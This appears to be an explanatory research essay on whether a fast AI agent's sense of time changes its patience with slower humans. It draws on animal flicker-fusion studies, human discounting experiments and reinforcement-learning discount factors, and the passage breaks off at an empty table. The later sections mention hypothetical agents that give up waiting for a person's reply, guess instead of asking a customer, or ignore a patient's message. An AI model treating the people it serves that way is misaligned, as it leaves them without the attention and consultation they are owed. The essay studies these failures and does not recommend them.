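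That average is lower than the usual figure for humans. Differences in equipment and procedure probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, a review of the measure, cites human ranges of 10 to 60 Hz and 50 to 90 Hz. In the 2024 study, everyone used the same box, and 49 people took the test three times on different days. About 80 percent of the variance came from differences between people, so a person's limit seems to be a fairly stable trait.

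In his thesis, Haarlem also compared 25 non-athletes with 12 rowers and 10 players of hurling, a fast Irish ball game. The rowers averaged 55 Hz, the hurlers 53 and the non-athletes 48. Haarlem had expected the hurlers to have the fastest vision, but the difference between rowers and hurlers could easily be chance in such small groups. Both kinds of athlete were clearly faster than the non-athletes. Fitness may speed up vision, or people with fast vision may be more likely to succeed in sport.

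The fastest person in the 2024 study could see flicker at almost twice the rate of the slowest, but it would be odd to conclude that the same afternoon felt almost twice as long to the faster person.

### From fast eyes to slow time

An animal that lived in slower time would experience more in each second, so the second would feel longer. Schukraft first examined this possibility in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different animals. He estimated a chance of about 70 percent that species differ in this way enough to matter morally, meaning that some animals experience time at least twice as fast as some others for at least half their waking lives.

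His evidence was indirect. People who have been in car crashes often say that time slowed down, which suggests that the rate of experience can change, unless they only remember it that way. Animals also react at very different speeds. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, and some flies startle within 5 thousandths of a second, while a person takes 30 to 50 thousandths to blink at a puff of air. But small muscles are quicker to move, and a startled fly may not be thinking at all. There is also some evidence that brains differ less in speed than bodies do. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks*, a review that covers brain rhythms, reports that mammal brains from mouse to whale work on almost the same time scales, even though their sizes differ by a factor of 10,000.

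In his second report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft asked whether flicker fusion frequency could show which animals live in slower time. The argument that it could is that fast vision and fast conscious thought may evolve together. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to work out whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. If it makes these choices consciously, natural selection should favour faster conscious thought along with faster eyes. A tsetse fly also has very fast vision, but its behaviour is probably more fixed, so it would gain less from extra time to think. Schukraft also cites evidence that people need about the same gap between two events to tell which came first, whether they see, hear or feel them, so an animal with one fast sense may have other fast senses too.

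On the other hand, a person's flicker fusion frequency falls in a dim room without any change in how fast time seems to pass. A fly becomes harder to follow by eye, but the pitch of its buzz stays the same. Schukraft therefore considers only the highest flicker fusion frequency an animal can reach. Fast eyes may also serve reactions that involve no experience. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel the pain, and one fly's pursuit of another seems to follow simple built-in rules.

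Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether fear speeds up vision. In their experiment, which Schukraft describes, 20 volunteers fell 31 metres at an amusement park in Dallas while trying to read rapidly flashing digits. The volunteers judged that their own falls had lasted 36 percent longer than other people's, but they could not make out faster flicker than they could on the ground. They knew they were safe, so perhaps time never slowed for them. Vision and the sense of duration do sometimes change together. In a 2012 experiment, Hagura and colleagues found that just before people reached for something, flicker seemed slower to them and they detected more of the letters that flashed by.

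Even if an animal's vision is fast, the rest of its mind may not be. According to *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception*, brain scans suggest that the brain has no single central clock, and it probably uses different regions for timing intervals shorter than a second than for timing longer ones.

Schukraft turned his judgements into probabilities:

1. There is a 45 percent chance that people sometimes experience real changes in the rate of subjective time.
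2. If they do, there is a 90 percent chance that species differ in their usual rates. If they don't, the chance is 55 percent.
3. The overall chance that species differ is therefore 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.55, or about 71 percent.
4. If species do differ, there is a 55 percent chance that flicker fusion frequency roughly tracks the differences under ideal conditions.
5. The chance that it tracks them is therefore 0.71 × 0.55, or about 39 percent.

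The ideal conditions exclude many animals, because Schukraft expects flicker fusion frequency to be informative only for species that live in bright places, rely heavily on sight and behave flexibly. He gives it a 1 percent chance of working under all conditions. He also warns that an animal with twice the flicker fusion frequency need not have twice as much experience per second. Mogensen, in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, would replace the 70 percent with 10 to 30 percent, mainly because he doubts that differences in the experience of time matter morally.

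### Are fast-seeing animals less patient?

None of these comparative studies tested whether animals with faster vision are less patient or pay less attention to slow events. Schukraft wrote in *Research summary the subjective experience of time* that only a handful of studies had tried to measure differences in subjective time directly in people, and that none had tried it in other animals.

In Haarlem's data on feeding, ambush predators, which spend much of their time waiting, averaged 32 Hz, less than half the figure for active hunters. He explains that an animal that keeps still doesn't have to cope with the blur of its own movement, and often strikes in a fixed way, without adjusting to what the prey does. It can therefore give up speed for a sharper image. This explanation doesn't require a link between the speed of an animal's vision and its patience. Grazers also have fast eyes, even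 though their food doesn't move.

A direct test could offer different species a choice between a little food now and more later, but metabolism would make the results hard to interpret. Animals with a high metabolic rate tend to see faster and use up their reserves sooner, so a small bird might take the early meal because it needs food sooner. Fast vision doesn't rule out persistence, since a female pied flycatcher will sit on her eggs for about two weeks.

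A little more evidence suggests that fast vision makes slow events harder to see. Haarlem and colleagues mention that slower vision may be better for working out where a slow object is heading. Donner explains that the human eye is less sensitive to very slow changes in brightness than to somewhat faster ones, because opposing signals in the retina partly cancel out. In this limited sense, slow events can be less noticeable. But memory can make up for what the eye misses. For example, people can't see a clock's hour hand moving, but they can tell that it has moved because they remember where it was at breakfast.

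### From dragonflies to AI

The fastest animals in the table see only 4.6 times as fast as people. Subjective time may vary somewhat more than vision does. In his first report, Schukraft estimated that species differ by a factor of 100 at most, with humans near the middle, and that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many moments of experience per second as people. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes about 170 times as fast as people talk. An effect too weak to notice in a flycatcher might be strong at that ratio, but we can't tell from the animal data.

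The only ratio in the table anywhere near 170 is between people and the crown-of-thorns starfish, with people seeing about 90 times faster. Divers on the Great Barrier Reef nevertheless search for these starfish and kill them, because the starfish eat coral.

Flicker fusion frequency is also the wrong measure for this comparison, because it shows how quickly an eye can register changes, while an AI's speed ratio describes how much thinking the AI does. Many phones can film at 240 frames a second, faster than a flycatcher can see, but they don't deliberate about what they film. A language model that reads text has no frame rate.

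Evolution has roughly matched animals' eyes to the speed of the things they need to see. A dragonfly has fast vision because it hunts flying insects, so its prey isn't slow by its standards. Companies make language models faster because customers want quick answers, but the customers themselves don't speed up. A fast model may therefore deal all day with people much slower than it is, a situation a dragonfly rarely faces.

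## Are people with faster inner clocks less patient?

People, unlike animals, can report how long a wait felt. Psychologists can also test how fast a person's inner clock runs by asking them to press a key when they think ten seconds have passed. Someone with a fast clock presses early. According to the internal clock speed hypothesis, a delay feels longer to such a person and so bothers them more, which makes them discount later rewards more steeply. If that is right, it would be the most direct evidence yet that subjective speed changes time preference.

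A person can have a fast inner clock without thinking fast. Someone who presses after eight seconds, believing ten have passed, has misjudged the time but hasn't necessarily done ten seconds' worth of thinking.

### Discounting a delay by how long it feels

To include the inner clock in the standard discounting formula, replace the real delay t with the perceived delay τ(t):

V = A·exp(−k·τ(t))

As before, A is the outcome's value on arrival and V is its value now. The discount rate per unit of perceived time is k. *A neuroeconomic theory of rational addiction and nonlinear time-perception* (2011) treats k as a person's intrinsic impatience, separate from the numbers that describe their sense of time.

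The simplest fast clock runs s times as fast as real time at every delay, so τ(t) = s·t. The formula then becomes V = A·exp(−k·s·t), which is ordinary discounting at a rate of k·s. Suppose Anna discounts at 5 percent per perceived year and her clock runs twice as fast as real time, while Ben discounts at 10 percent and his clock is accurate. They will always make the same choice between money now and more money later. In *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026), Maturo, Cruz Rambaud and colleagues make the general point that researchers can infer only the product k·τ(t) from people's choices. To tell whether someone is impatient or has a fast clock, researchers have to measure the clock separately.

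If k is zero, the speed of the clock doesn't matter. Maturo and colleagues asked 141 people how much money today would be worth the same to them as 100 euros after each of 13 delays, from a week to five years. Sixty-one answered 100 euros every time. Some may not have thought hard about the question, but if they meant their answers, a faster inner clock wouldn't make them impatient. The same is true of an AI that has no pure time preference.

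In *Changes in time preference may simply be induced by changes in time*, Mitra and Srivastava simulated someone choosing between 100 now and 150 in a year. They kept the discount rate fixed and varied how long the year felt, from 180 days to 545. When the year felt longer, the simulated person chose the 150 less often, and an observer who assumed the person's inner clock was accurate would have inferred a higher discount rate.

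The direction of this result follows from the formula, but its size depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the simulation, a person who takes the 150 90 percent of the time almost never takes it once the year feels like 545 days. If the rewards are 10 and 15 instead of 100 and 150, the rate falls only from 90 percent to 73 percent. The simulation used no human data, so it can't show how much a fast clock affects real choices.

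### Why the first month costs the most

People usually discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more and more slowly, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. For example, many would rather have 100 euros today than 150 in a month, but would choose 150 euros in thirteen months over 100 in twelve. Someone with a steady discount rate would make the same choice both times, because each involves waiting one extra month for 50 more euros.

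Takahashi (2005), in *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception*, suggested that people might discount steadily but misjudge the delay. A sound has to get louder by a fixed proportion for people to notice the change, so perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of the real intensity. Takahashi supposed that time works the same way:

1. Perceived delay grows as τ(t) = a·ln(1 + b·t), where a and b are positive constants. Each extra month adds less perceived time than the one before.
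2. The person discounts perceived delay at a steady rate, so V = A·exp(−k·a·ln(1 + b·t)).
3. Since exp(−n·ln x) is the same as 1/xⁿ, this simplifies to V = A/(1 + b·t)^(k·a), which is the general formula for hyperbolic discounting.

When b is 1 per month and k·a is 1, a payment of 100 euros is worth 50 now if it is delayed by one month, 25 if delayed by three months and 12.5 if delayed by seven, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. The 150 euros due in a month are worth 75 now, so the person prefers 100 euros immediately. But 150 euros in thirteen months is worth 10.7 now and 100 euros in twelve months is worth 7.7, so the person chooses to wait the extra month.

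A speed-up would affect a logarithmic clock differently from a proportional one. If an AI with a proportional clock ran 170 times faster than people and discounted by 5 percent per subjective year, value would halve every calendar month, so it would take 100 in twelve months over 150 in thirteen. If it instead perceived delay logarithmically, as in Takahashi's formula, the speed-up would add nearly the same amount of perceived time to both delays. It would still choose the 150, and its choices between any two distant outcomes would hardly change. But both sums would lose almost all their value compared with money today, so it would strongly favour the present.

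#### Correcting for perceived time

Others have since tested Takahashi's hypothesis. Zauberman and colleagues (2009) asked people to show on a line how far away various future dates felt. According to Maturo and colleagues, perceived delay grew more slowly than calendar time, and discounting looked steadier when the researchers calculated it from perceived delay.

Experimenters in London later repeated the test with real money. They asked 178 people to mark on a line how long six delays felt, from one day to a year. The participants also made 108 choices between £100 sooner and a larger sum later, and each person had a 5 percent chance of being paid according to one of their choices. In calendar time, their annual discount rates fell from about 110 percent for the shortest delays to 57 percent for the longest. After the experimenters corrected for perceived time, the rates lay between 12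 and 25 percent, with no clear difference between delays of a week and a year. Even after this correction, people were more impatient when the sooner payment was due the same day.

This suggests that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from how people perceive time. It doesn't show that people with faster clocks are less patient, because the experimenters applied the same average correction to everyone.

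Maturo and colleagues used the choices of 60 people to infer a curve of perceived time for each person, then compared it with where that person placed the same delays on a line. The average of the curves mostly flattened with delay, as Takahashi's hypothesis predicts, but the individual curves had no detectable relationship to the placements on the line. A study this small could have missed a weak relationship. Still, a curve inferred from choices may reflect something other than how long a delay feels.

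### Sitting through a wait and reading about one

In all these experiments, people chose between described delays without having to wait through them. Xu, Vincent and Gonzalez-Vallejo (2020), in *Waiting in inter-temporal choice tasks affects discounting and subjective time perception*, compared choices made with and without waiting between them. They gave 190 students 50 choices each between a small coin at once and a larger one after 7 to 101 seconds. Some students had to wait after each choice while the larger coin fell slowly down the screen. The others made all their choices first and did all their waiting at the end, so the same choices led to the same total wait in both groups.

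The students who waited after each choice were much less patient. When the larger coin was worth 30 cents, they took it in 59 percent of trials with a 7-second delay and 28 percent of trials with a 101-second delay. Those who waited at the end chose it in 79 and 48 percent, respectively. Students who were waiting for a coin could give up and take the small one. Of the trials in which they had first decided to wait, they did so in 6 to 14 percent at 7 seconds and 25 to 36 percent at 101 seconds, depending on the group and the experiment.

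To separate impatience from time perception, Xu and colleagues fitted a formula with two parameters, one for how steeply value falls overall and one for how perceived time curves relative to clock time. Both were higher when students waited after each choice. In that group, each further second seemed to feel longer than the one before, whereas Takahashi's logarithm implies that each feels shorter. However, the researchers inferred this from the students' choices and didn't ask how long the waits felt. The result could equally mean that sitting still became more unpleasant as the wait went on.

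In a second experiment with another 190 students, some could wait to lose less money, while others could wait to gain more. Among those who waited after each choice, students facing a loss chose the 101-second wait in 31 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for those facing a gain. The model gave no substantial evidence that time felt shorter to the students facing a loss. They seem to have waited more because they cared more about avoiding a loss.

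A reward lost half its value in ten seconds to a minute, depending on the group. Someone who applied that rate to everything wouldn't work for a month before being paid. Choices about waiting a few seconds probably reflect how much people dislike sitting idle with a tempting coin in front of them. During a delay of months, people can get on with their lives, but they have to imagine the reward and may wonder whether it will arrive.

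When an AI chooses between 100 dollars today and 150 dollars in a year, it decides from a description of the delay, without waiting through the year. Its speed has no direct effect on that choice unless it somehow converts the year into its own subjective time.

For an agent, the closest equivalent to watching the coin fall is repeatedly checking for a person's reply to a question when it could go ahead without one. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance of giving up at each check. If it checks once a second, it has a 45 percent chance of giving up within ten minutes. If it runs 14 times faster and checks 14 times a second, it will almost certainly give up in that time. It is no less patient at any single check, but it has more chances to give up. This doesn't apply to an agent that stops computing until the reply arrives, because it makes no checks while it waits.

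### Do people with fast clocks choose sooner rewards?

Some earlier studies supported the hypothesis that people with faster internal clocks are less patient. Kim and Zauberman (2009) found a correlation of 0.31 between how long future delays felt to people and how steeply they discounted later rewards. But the researchers measured how people imagined delays of months, which may have little to do with how people keep track of time as it passes.

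Lukinova and Erlich (2021), in *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting*, tested 50 students on timing tasks that lasted from seconds to minutes. The students also made choices about delays of seconds, which they sat through, and delays of days. The researchers expected clock speed to affect choices about the short delays but not the long ones. They found some evidence that clock speed helped explain why a person's choices differed between short and long delays, but concluded that its overall contribution was very small.

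George, Moll and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 226 people in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*. Each participant saw a target time between 2 and 16 seconds and pressed a key when they thought that much time had passed. Then, for 20 minutes, they chose between a smaller reward of 2 to 8 points after one second and a larger reward of 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds, and sat through every delay they chose. They also answered questions about imaginary money, such as whether they preferred $504 now or $524 in a month.

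Clock speed was unrelated to patience in the waiting task (r = 0.08). On the money questions, people who pressed late, and so had slower clocks, chose the sooner sum slightly more often (r = 0.13). This weak trend is the opposite of what we would expect if faster clocks made people less patient. The two measures of patience were also unrelated to each other (r = −0.05), so someone who wouldn't wait 16 seconds for a few extra points was no more likely than anyone else to turn down extra money next month.

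The waiting task is a weaker test of the hypothesis than it looks. Participants had a fixed 20 minutes, so they could earn more by choosing whichever option gave more points per second. Including the pauses between choices, 8 points took 3.1 seconds, while 12 points after a 16-second delay took 18.1 seconds, so the smaller reward gave about four times as many points per second. If a person's clock runs twice as fast, both options seem to take twice as long, and that ratio stays the same. A participant who only wanted the most points would therefore choose the same way whatever the speed of their clock.

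The money questions avoid this problem, but even if the hypothesis is correct, it might predict only a weak correlation there. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, a typical student's discount rate differed from the average by a factor of three or four. If inner clocks typically differ by about 15 percent, and clock speed is unrelated to k, the correlation between clock speed and discounting would be only about 0.1. Measurement error would weaken it further. George and colleagues originally planned their study to detect correlations above 0.3. Their results count against a correlation of 0.1 in the predicted direction, but they don't rule out a much weaker one.

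#### Late pressers and early pressers

Another study from the same year seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards*, gave 1,050 students a timing task and selected people from the two extremes for further tests. The final sample was 25 students who overestimated time and 26 who underestimated it. When they chose between money today and more money in one or two months, the overestimators took the money today 57.9 percent of the time and the underestimators 51.2 percent.

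However, "overestimating time" can describe either a fast clock or a slow one. Someone who says a ten-second sound lasted twelve seconds has a fast clock, but someone who waits twelve seconds when asked to wait ten has a slow one. Yi and colleagues asked students to press when the target time had passed, and their overestimators appear to be those who pressed late. If so, the students with slower clocks were less patient, as in the weak trend that George and colleagues found. Yi and colleagues themselves link underestimation to a faster clock, even though they present their results as supporting the idea that longer perceived delays make people impatient.

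Selecting the extremes also made the difference look larger than it would among ordinary students. Even so, the gap was less than seven percentage points.

### Does impatience stretch time?

Even a clear correlation would not show that fast clocks cause impatience, because something else may affect both. *Impact of self-control and time perception on intertemporal choices* describes a study in which sleep-deprived people discounted later rewards more steeply and greatly overestimated how long intervals lasted. Tiredness may have made them worse at both resisting temptation and judging time.

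Takahashi pointed out that drugs such as alcohol, heroin and nicotine affect both discounting and the sense of time, and he suspected that they make people impulsive partly by distorting that sense. But these drugs also act on the brain's reward system, so they could make an immediate reward more tempting even if they had no effect on the sense of time.

Impatience could also make time feel slower, rather than the other way around. People who describe themselves as impulsive tend to get more irritated when they have to wait, and then overestimate how long the wait lasted. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a period feels longer when people pay more attention to its length. An impatient person in a waiting room keeps looking at the clock, which may be why half an hour seems so long to her. If so, speeding up her inner clock might do little to her patience, while a good book might make the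 time feel shorter.

An AI's speed is easier to change without changing anything else, because a company can run the same model on a faster chip without making it tired or irritated. But the human results are a poor guide to how a faster AI would behave. In George and colleagues' timing task, people pressed about 7 percent early on average, and Mitra and Srivastava's simulation stretched a year by only half. A model that writes 170 times as fast as people talk is far outside that range. A program can also give the model the time from the computer's clock, so it doesn't have to estimate the time from how much it has thought.

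## Does a reinforcement learning agent discount by its own steps or by the clock?

The standard discounting formula in reinforcement learning counts the agent's own steps, which take less clock time when the agent runs faster. Programmers write the formula, so anyone can check whether it counts steps or clock time, whereas researchers have to infer how the sense of time might affect patience in people.

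Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A robot might get a reward for every metre it walks, while a language model might get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

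An action can affect rewards long afterwards, so training needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual total is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γ·R₂ + γ²·R₃ + γ³·R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if γ is 1, all rewards count equally, however late they come.

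An agent's effective horizon is how far ahead it still gives outcomes noticeable weight. As a rule of thumb, this is about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value, and one 5,000 steps away keeps 0.7 percent.

### A reply that takes an hour

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 takes one step a minute and gets a reward of 1 when a person answers its question. If the answer is 60 minutes away, the reward is worth 0.999⁶⁰ now, or about 0.94.

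Engineers then make the agent 1,000 times faster, so that it takes a step every 0.06 seconds, but they leave γ at 0.999. The person still needs an hour, which is now 60,000 steps. The answer is now worth 0.999^60,000, or about 10^−26, and the agent's horizon has shrunk from almost 17 hours to one minute. It would give up the answer for almost any reward it could get in the next minute.

The engineers can undo this by replacing γ with γ' = γ^(1/1000), which is about 0.999999. The discount over 60,000 steps is then 0.999⁶⁰, so the answer is worth 0.94 again.

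| Length of a step | Discount factor per step | Effective horizon | Value of a reply in an hour | Value of a reply in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.999 | 17 hours | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 0.06 seconds | 0.999 | 1 minute | 10^−26 | 10^−626 |
| 0.06 seconds | 0.999999 | 17 hours | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The same correction works for any step length. Let γ be the discount factor for one unit of wall-clock time, and let δ be the length of a step in that unit:

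1. An outcome t units away is t/δ steps away.
2. Its weight should be γ^t however long the steps are, so the factor per step, γ_δ, must satisfy (γ_δ)^(t/δ) = γ^t.
3. Raising both sides to the power δ/t gives γ_δ = γ^δ.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier use this rule in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019) and show that it keeps the horizon nearly constant in physical time. Without it, the horizon is about δ/(1−γ), which falls towards zero as the steps get shorter. They also multiply rewards by δ when the agent earns them continuously, as a walking robot does. Otherwise, an agent that took 1,000 times as many steps would collect 1,000 times as much reward for the same walk. A one-off reward, such as the one for the person's answer, doesn't need this adjustment.

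An agent's speed therefore changes how it discounts only if the designer leaves the discount factor tied to steps. That mistake can be hard to spot, because a per-step factor may seem to give distant rewards more weight than it does. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. If its discount factor is 0.98 per step, rewards lose about half their value for each second of delay.

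The timing of the speed-up also matters. Programmers use γ to calculate the returns an agent learns from, and many agents never use it after training. If engineers train such an agent at one step a minute and then move it to a faster chip, it keeps the behavior it learned with a 17-hour horizon, though that behavior may not suit the new pace. If an agent plans by calculating discounted returns as it runs, its horizon will immediately shrink in clock time.

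### When steps vary in length

The rule γ_δ = γ^δ is simplest when all steps last the same amount of time. But after an agent asks someone a question, its next decision may come two seconds or two days later. Researchers handle this with semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions can last for varying lengths of time (*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, 2026).

Such an action is often an option, which specifies when it may start, what the agent does while it runs and when it ends. For example, "wait for the reply" could start once the agent has sent a question, do nothing while it runs, and end when an answer arrives or two hours have passed. *Refining Manually-Designed Symbol Grounding and High-Level Planning by Policy Gradients* (2018) writes out the return for a series of options. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

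G = R₁ + γ^τ₁·R₂ + γ^(τ₁+τ₂)·R₃ + …

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are how long the first and second options took. The exponent is the elapsed time, regardless of how many decisions the agent made. If the designer measures τ in minutes and sets γ to 0.999, a reward after an hour has a weight of 0.94, and a reward after a day has a weight of 0.24. But if the designer measures τ in the agent's own basic steps, the original problem returns.

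Counting each decision as one step can also make an agent too patient. An agent that sleeps until the person's answer arrives makes only one decision, so the answer keeps 99.9 percent of its value whether it takes an hour or a month. An otherwise identical agent that checks for the same answer 60,000 times in an hour values it at almost nothing.

#### The first wait is free

De Asis and Sutton noticed another flaw in the usual return when steps vary in length. It gives the first reward, R₁, full weight no matter how long that reward took to arrive. Semi-Markov methods can avoid this if the agent can time each reward within a long action, but sometimes it knows only how long the whole action took. De Asis and Sutton correct the flaw by starting to discount earlier, so that a first reward arriving after time Δ has weight γ^Δ.

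The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent can guess what a customer wants, which takes a minute and earns an average reward of 0.95, or ask the customer, which takes an hour and earns 1. The usual return is 0.95 for guessing and 1 for asking, so the agent asks. If γ is 0.999 per minute, the corrected return is 0.949 for guessing and 0.942 for asking, so the agent guesses. When an agent discounts by the clock, a change in its speed doesn't change how much it discounts a reward for a given human delay, but it still values the reward less the longer the person takes.

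De Asis and Sutton tested the correction on a simulated motor. Time steps averaged 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with random variation and a 1 percent chance of a delay of about a second. With both well tuned, the corrected version never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did significantly better, especially with longer steps. If all steps last equally long, the correction multiplies every return by the same number, so it changes no decisions.

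### Learning from very short steps

Even with the right discount factor, a faster agent may learn worse. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the return from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences between these returns shrink in proportion to the length of a step.

Suppose that ignoring a patient's message for a minute lowers an agent's expected return by 0.01. If the agent can reconsider after 0.06 seconds, ignoring the message for one step lowers the return by only about 0.00001. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.001 can detect the first loss but not the second. It may keep ignoring the message, although each minute of doing so still lowers the return by 0.01. The same thing happens with every kind of action, so the agent has no particular bias against slow people. A fast robot would be just as unsure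 how to move its leg.

Short steps also affect what the agent can learn from the past. Many agents store a fixed number of past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. A buffer of a million steps covers almost two years at one step a minute, but only 17 hours at 1,000 times that speed. If a person replies once a day, the slow agent's buffer holds nearly 700 replies and the fast agent's holds one at most. Human events can therefore become less salient to a faster system. Tallec and colleagues point out that designers could enlarge the buffer as steps get shorter, but that this would need much more memory.

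Their remedy for the vanishing differences, Deep Advantage Updating, has the agent learn two quantities separately. One is the overall value of its situation, V. The other is how much better or worse each action is, divided by the length of a step:

A = (Q − V)/δ

Q is the estimated return after taking the action. In the example above, a difference of 0.01 over one minute and a difference of 0.00001 over a thousandth of a minute both equal 0.01 per minute, so the agent can still compare the actions. The method also scales the learning rate to the step length. It makes each random experiment last several steps, because random actions that change every few milliseconds mostly cancel each other out.

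Tallec and colleagues compared the new method with standard methods on simulated control tasks. They had already corrected the standard methods' discount factor, so short-sightedness could not explain any failures. The new method worked at every step length tested on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The standard methods got worse or less reliable with shorter steps on several tasks. The pole-balancing results were too noisy to interpret, and the new method was still sensitive to step length on a running robot called Half-Cheetah.

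Most training of language models uses policy gradient methods, which directly raise or lower the probability of each action. Tallec and colleagues did not study these methods. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that in an unpredictable environment, random variation in the learning signal can grow without limit as steps get shorter. Their solution lets an agent repeat an action until its situation changes by more than a set amount. In eight simulated robot environments, this made performance mostly independent of step length. An agent waiting for a person could similarly decide once to wait and reconsider only when something happened.

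### What is a step for a language model?

A text doesn't change while a language model chooses the next token, unlike a robot, which keeps moving while its controller chooses the next action. If each token is a step, a faster chip shortens the steps without adding any to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol needs the same number of tokens to write a given answer at 750 tokens a second as at 54. Waiting an hour for a person adds steps only if the model spends the hour writing or checking for a reply.

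Training usually doesn't discount these steps. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. They can do this because each episode, or attempt at a task, has a limited length, so the return can't become infinite. In many set-ups the model gets a single reward at the end, and with γ = 1 that reward counts in full whether the model wrote ten tokens or ten thousand.

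However, the return includes nothing that happens after the episode. If a model advises a patient and a person or program scores the advice when the conversation ends, her recovery a year later has no direct effect on the return. The score reflects her recovery only if the scorer tries to predict it.

#### Discounts that shorten answers

Some researchers do set γ below 1, usually to save computing time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) discounted the reward for a correct answer according to how many tokens the model used for reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this shortened the Qwen2.5 7B model's answers from 218 tokens to 170 on average, and accuracy stayed at 91 percent.

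They also worked out when this is safe. If a model succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts last L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its discounted return is approximately:

p·(1 − (1−γ)·(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, the best approach is the one with the highest p, and L matters only between approaches that succeed equally often. A lower γ can favour a quick approach that fails more often. For example, suppose a model succeeds 89 percent of the time in 100 steps, or 90 percent of the time in 1,000 steps if it double-checks its work. The training return favours double-checking only if γ is above about 0.999988. Ayoub and colleagues avoided the problem by lowering γ only as far as they could without losing accuracy in training.

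A steeper discount did more damage in an experiment that Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *ProCredit*. They trained agents to complete tasks in simulated apps, such as changing the alarms on a phone. Each step was one turn, in which the agent acts and sees the result. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 turns. The first turn of a successful attempt is credited with 38 percent of the final reward if the attempt takes 20 turns, but only 14 percent if it takes 40. They call this a "length tax".

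They trained each of three model sizes three times with γ = 0.95 and three times with γ = 1. The table gives the average percentage of tasks the agents completed.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 |

The difference for the smallest model could be chance, but the others are large. The discounted agents took fewer turns and failed more often on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. If an agent had to ask a person something, the length tax would apply to that turn too, and it would be the same whether the person answered in a second or a day.

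#### Penalties and limits

Designers can also discourage length without a discount factor, most simply by subtracting a little reward for every step. Ayoub and colleagues describe this penalty as equivalent to discounting when it is small. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such penalties can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem.

Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, had a more elaborate penalty during training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it as:

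C(x) = ((1 + k·x)^(1−q) − 1) / (k·(1−q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit adds less to the penalty than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, a unit adds about 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 once the total has reached 99. This pushes the model to finish easy tasks quickly but lets it work longer on hard ones. The total includes the text that tools return, so if the model consulted a colleague through a tool, the penalty would increase with the length of the answer but not with the time it took to arrive.

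Other designers cap the number of turns. *GEM* (2025) argues that a γ below 1 is incompatible with GRPO, a popular training method, and notes that researchers who use GRPO have instead adjusted the cap to get efficient behaviour. With a cap, taking more turns doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as it finishes within the limit.

#### Rewards for finishing sooner

The Chinese company MiniMax rewarded its M2 models for finishing tasks sooner by the clock. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reward that falls as the ratio of the time a task took to a baseline time rises. In *Forge*, its page about the training system, MiniMax explains that agents trained only for correctness may be slow in practice. The reward encourages agents to run several tools at once.

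This kind of reward penalizes waiting for people. If the baseline is ten minutes, an hour's wait adds 6 to the ratio. If developers lower the baseline to one minute because their models have become faster, the same hour adds 60. A speed-up could therefore increase the penalty for waiting for people, even though the reward uses wall-clock time.

Small changes in such rewards can greatly change how an agent treats a person who is still talking. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes language agents that can call a tool, such as a calculator, before the user has finished speaking. In one type of task, the agent initially called the tool early every time. After training with a reward that gave no credit for early action in that task, it did so only 21 percent of the time. When the researchers restored the credit and retrained the agent, the figure rose to 61 percent, with a typical lead of three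 seconds. Overall accuracy was 80 percent under both rewards, so the change in timing came from whether early action earned credit.

A time limit is another implicit penalty on waiting. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that when tools are much slower than the model, the number of rounds an agent can complete is roughly the time limit divided by the time each tool call takes. If the tool is a person who takes an hour to reply, an agent with a two-hour limit can ask at most two questions in sequence, however fast it thinks.

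The table compares what these methods would charge an agent for waiting an hour for a reply.

| Training method | What it counts | Agent sleeps until the reply | Agent checks once a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
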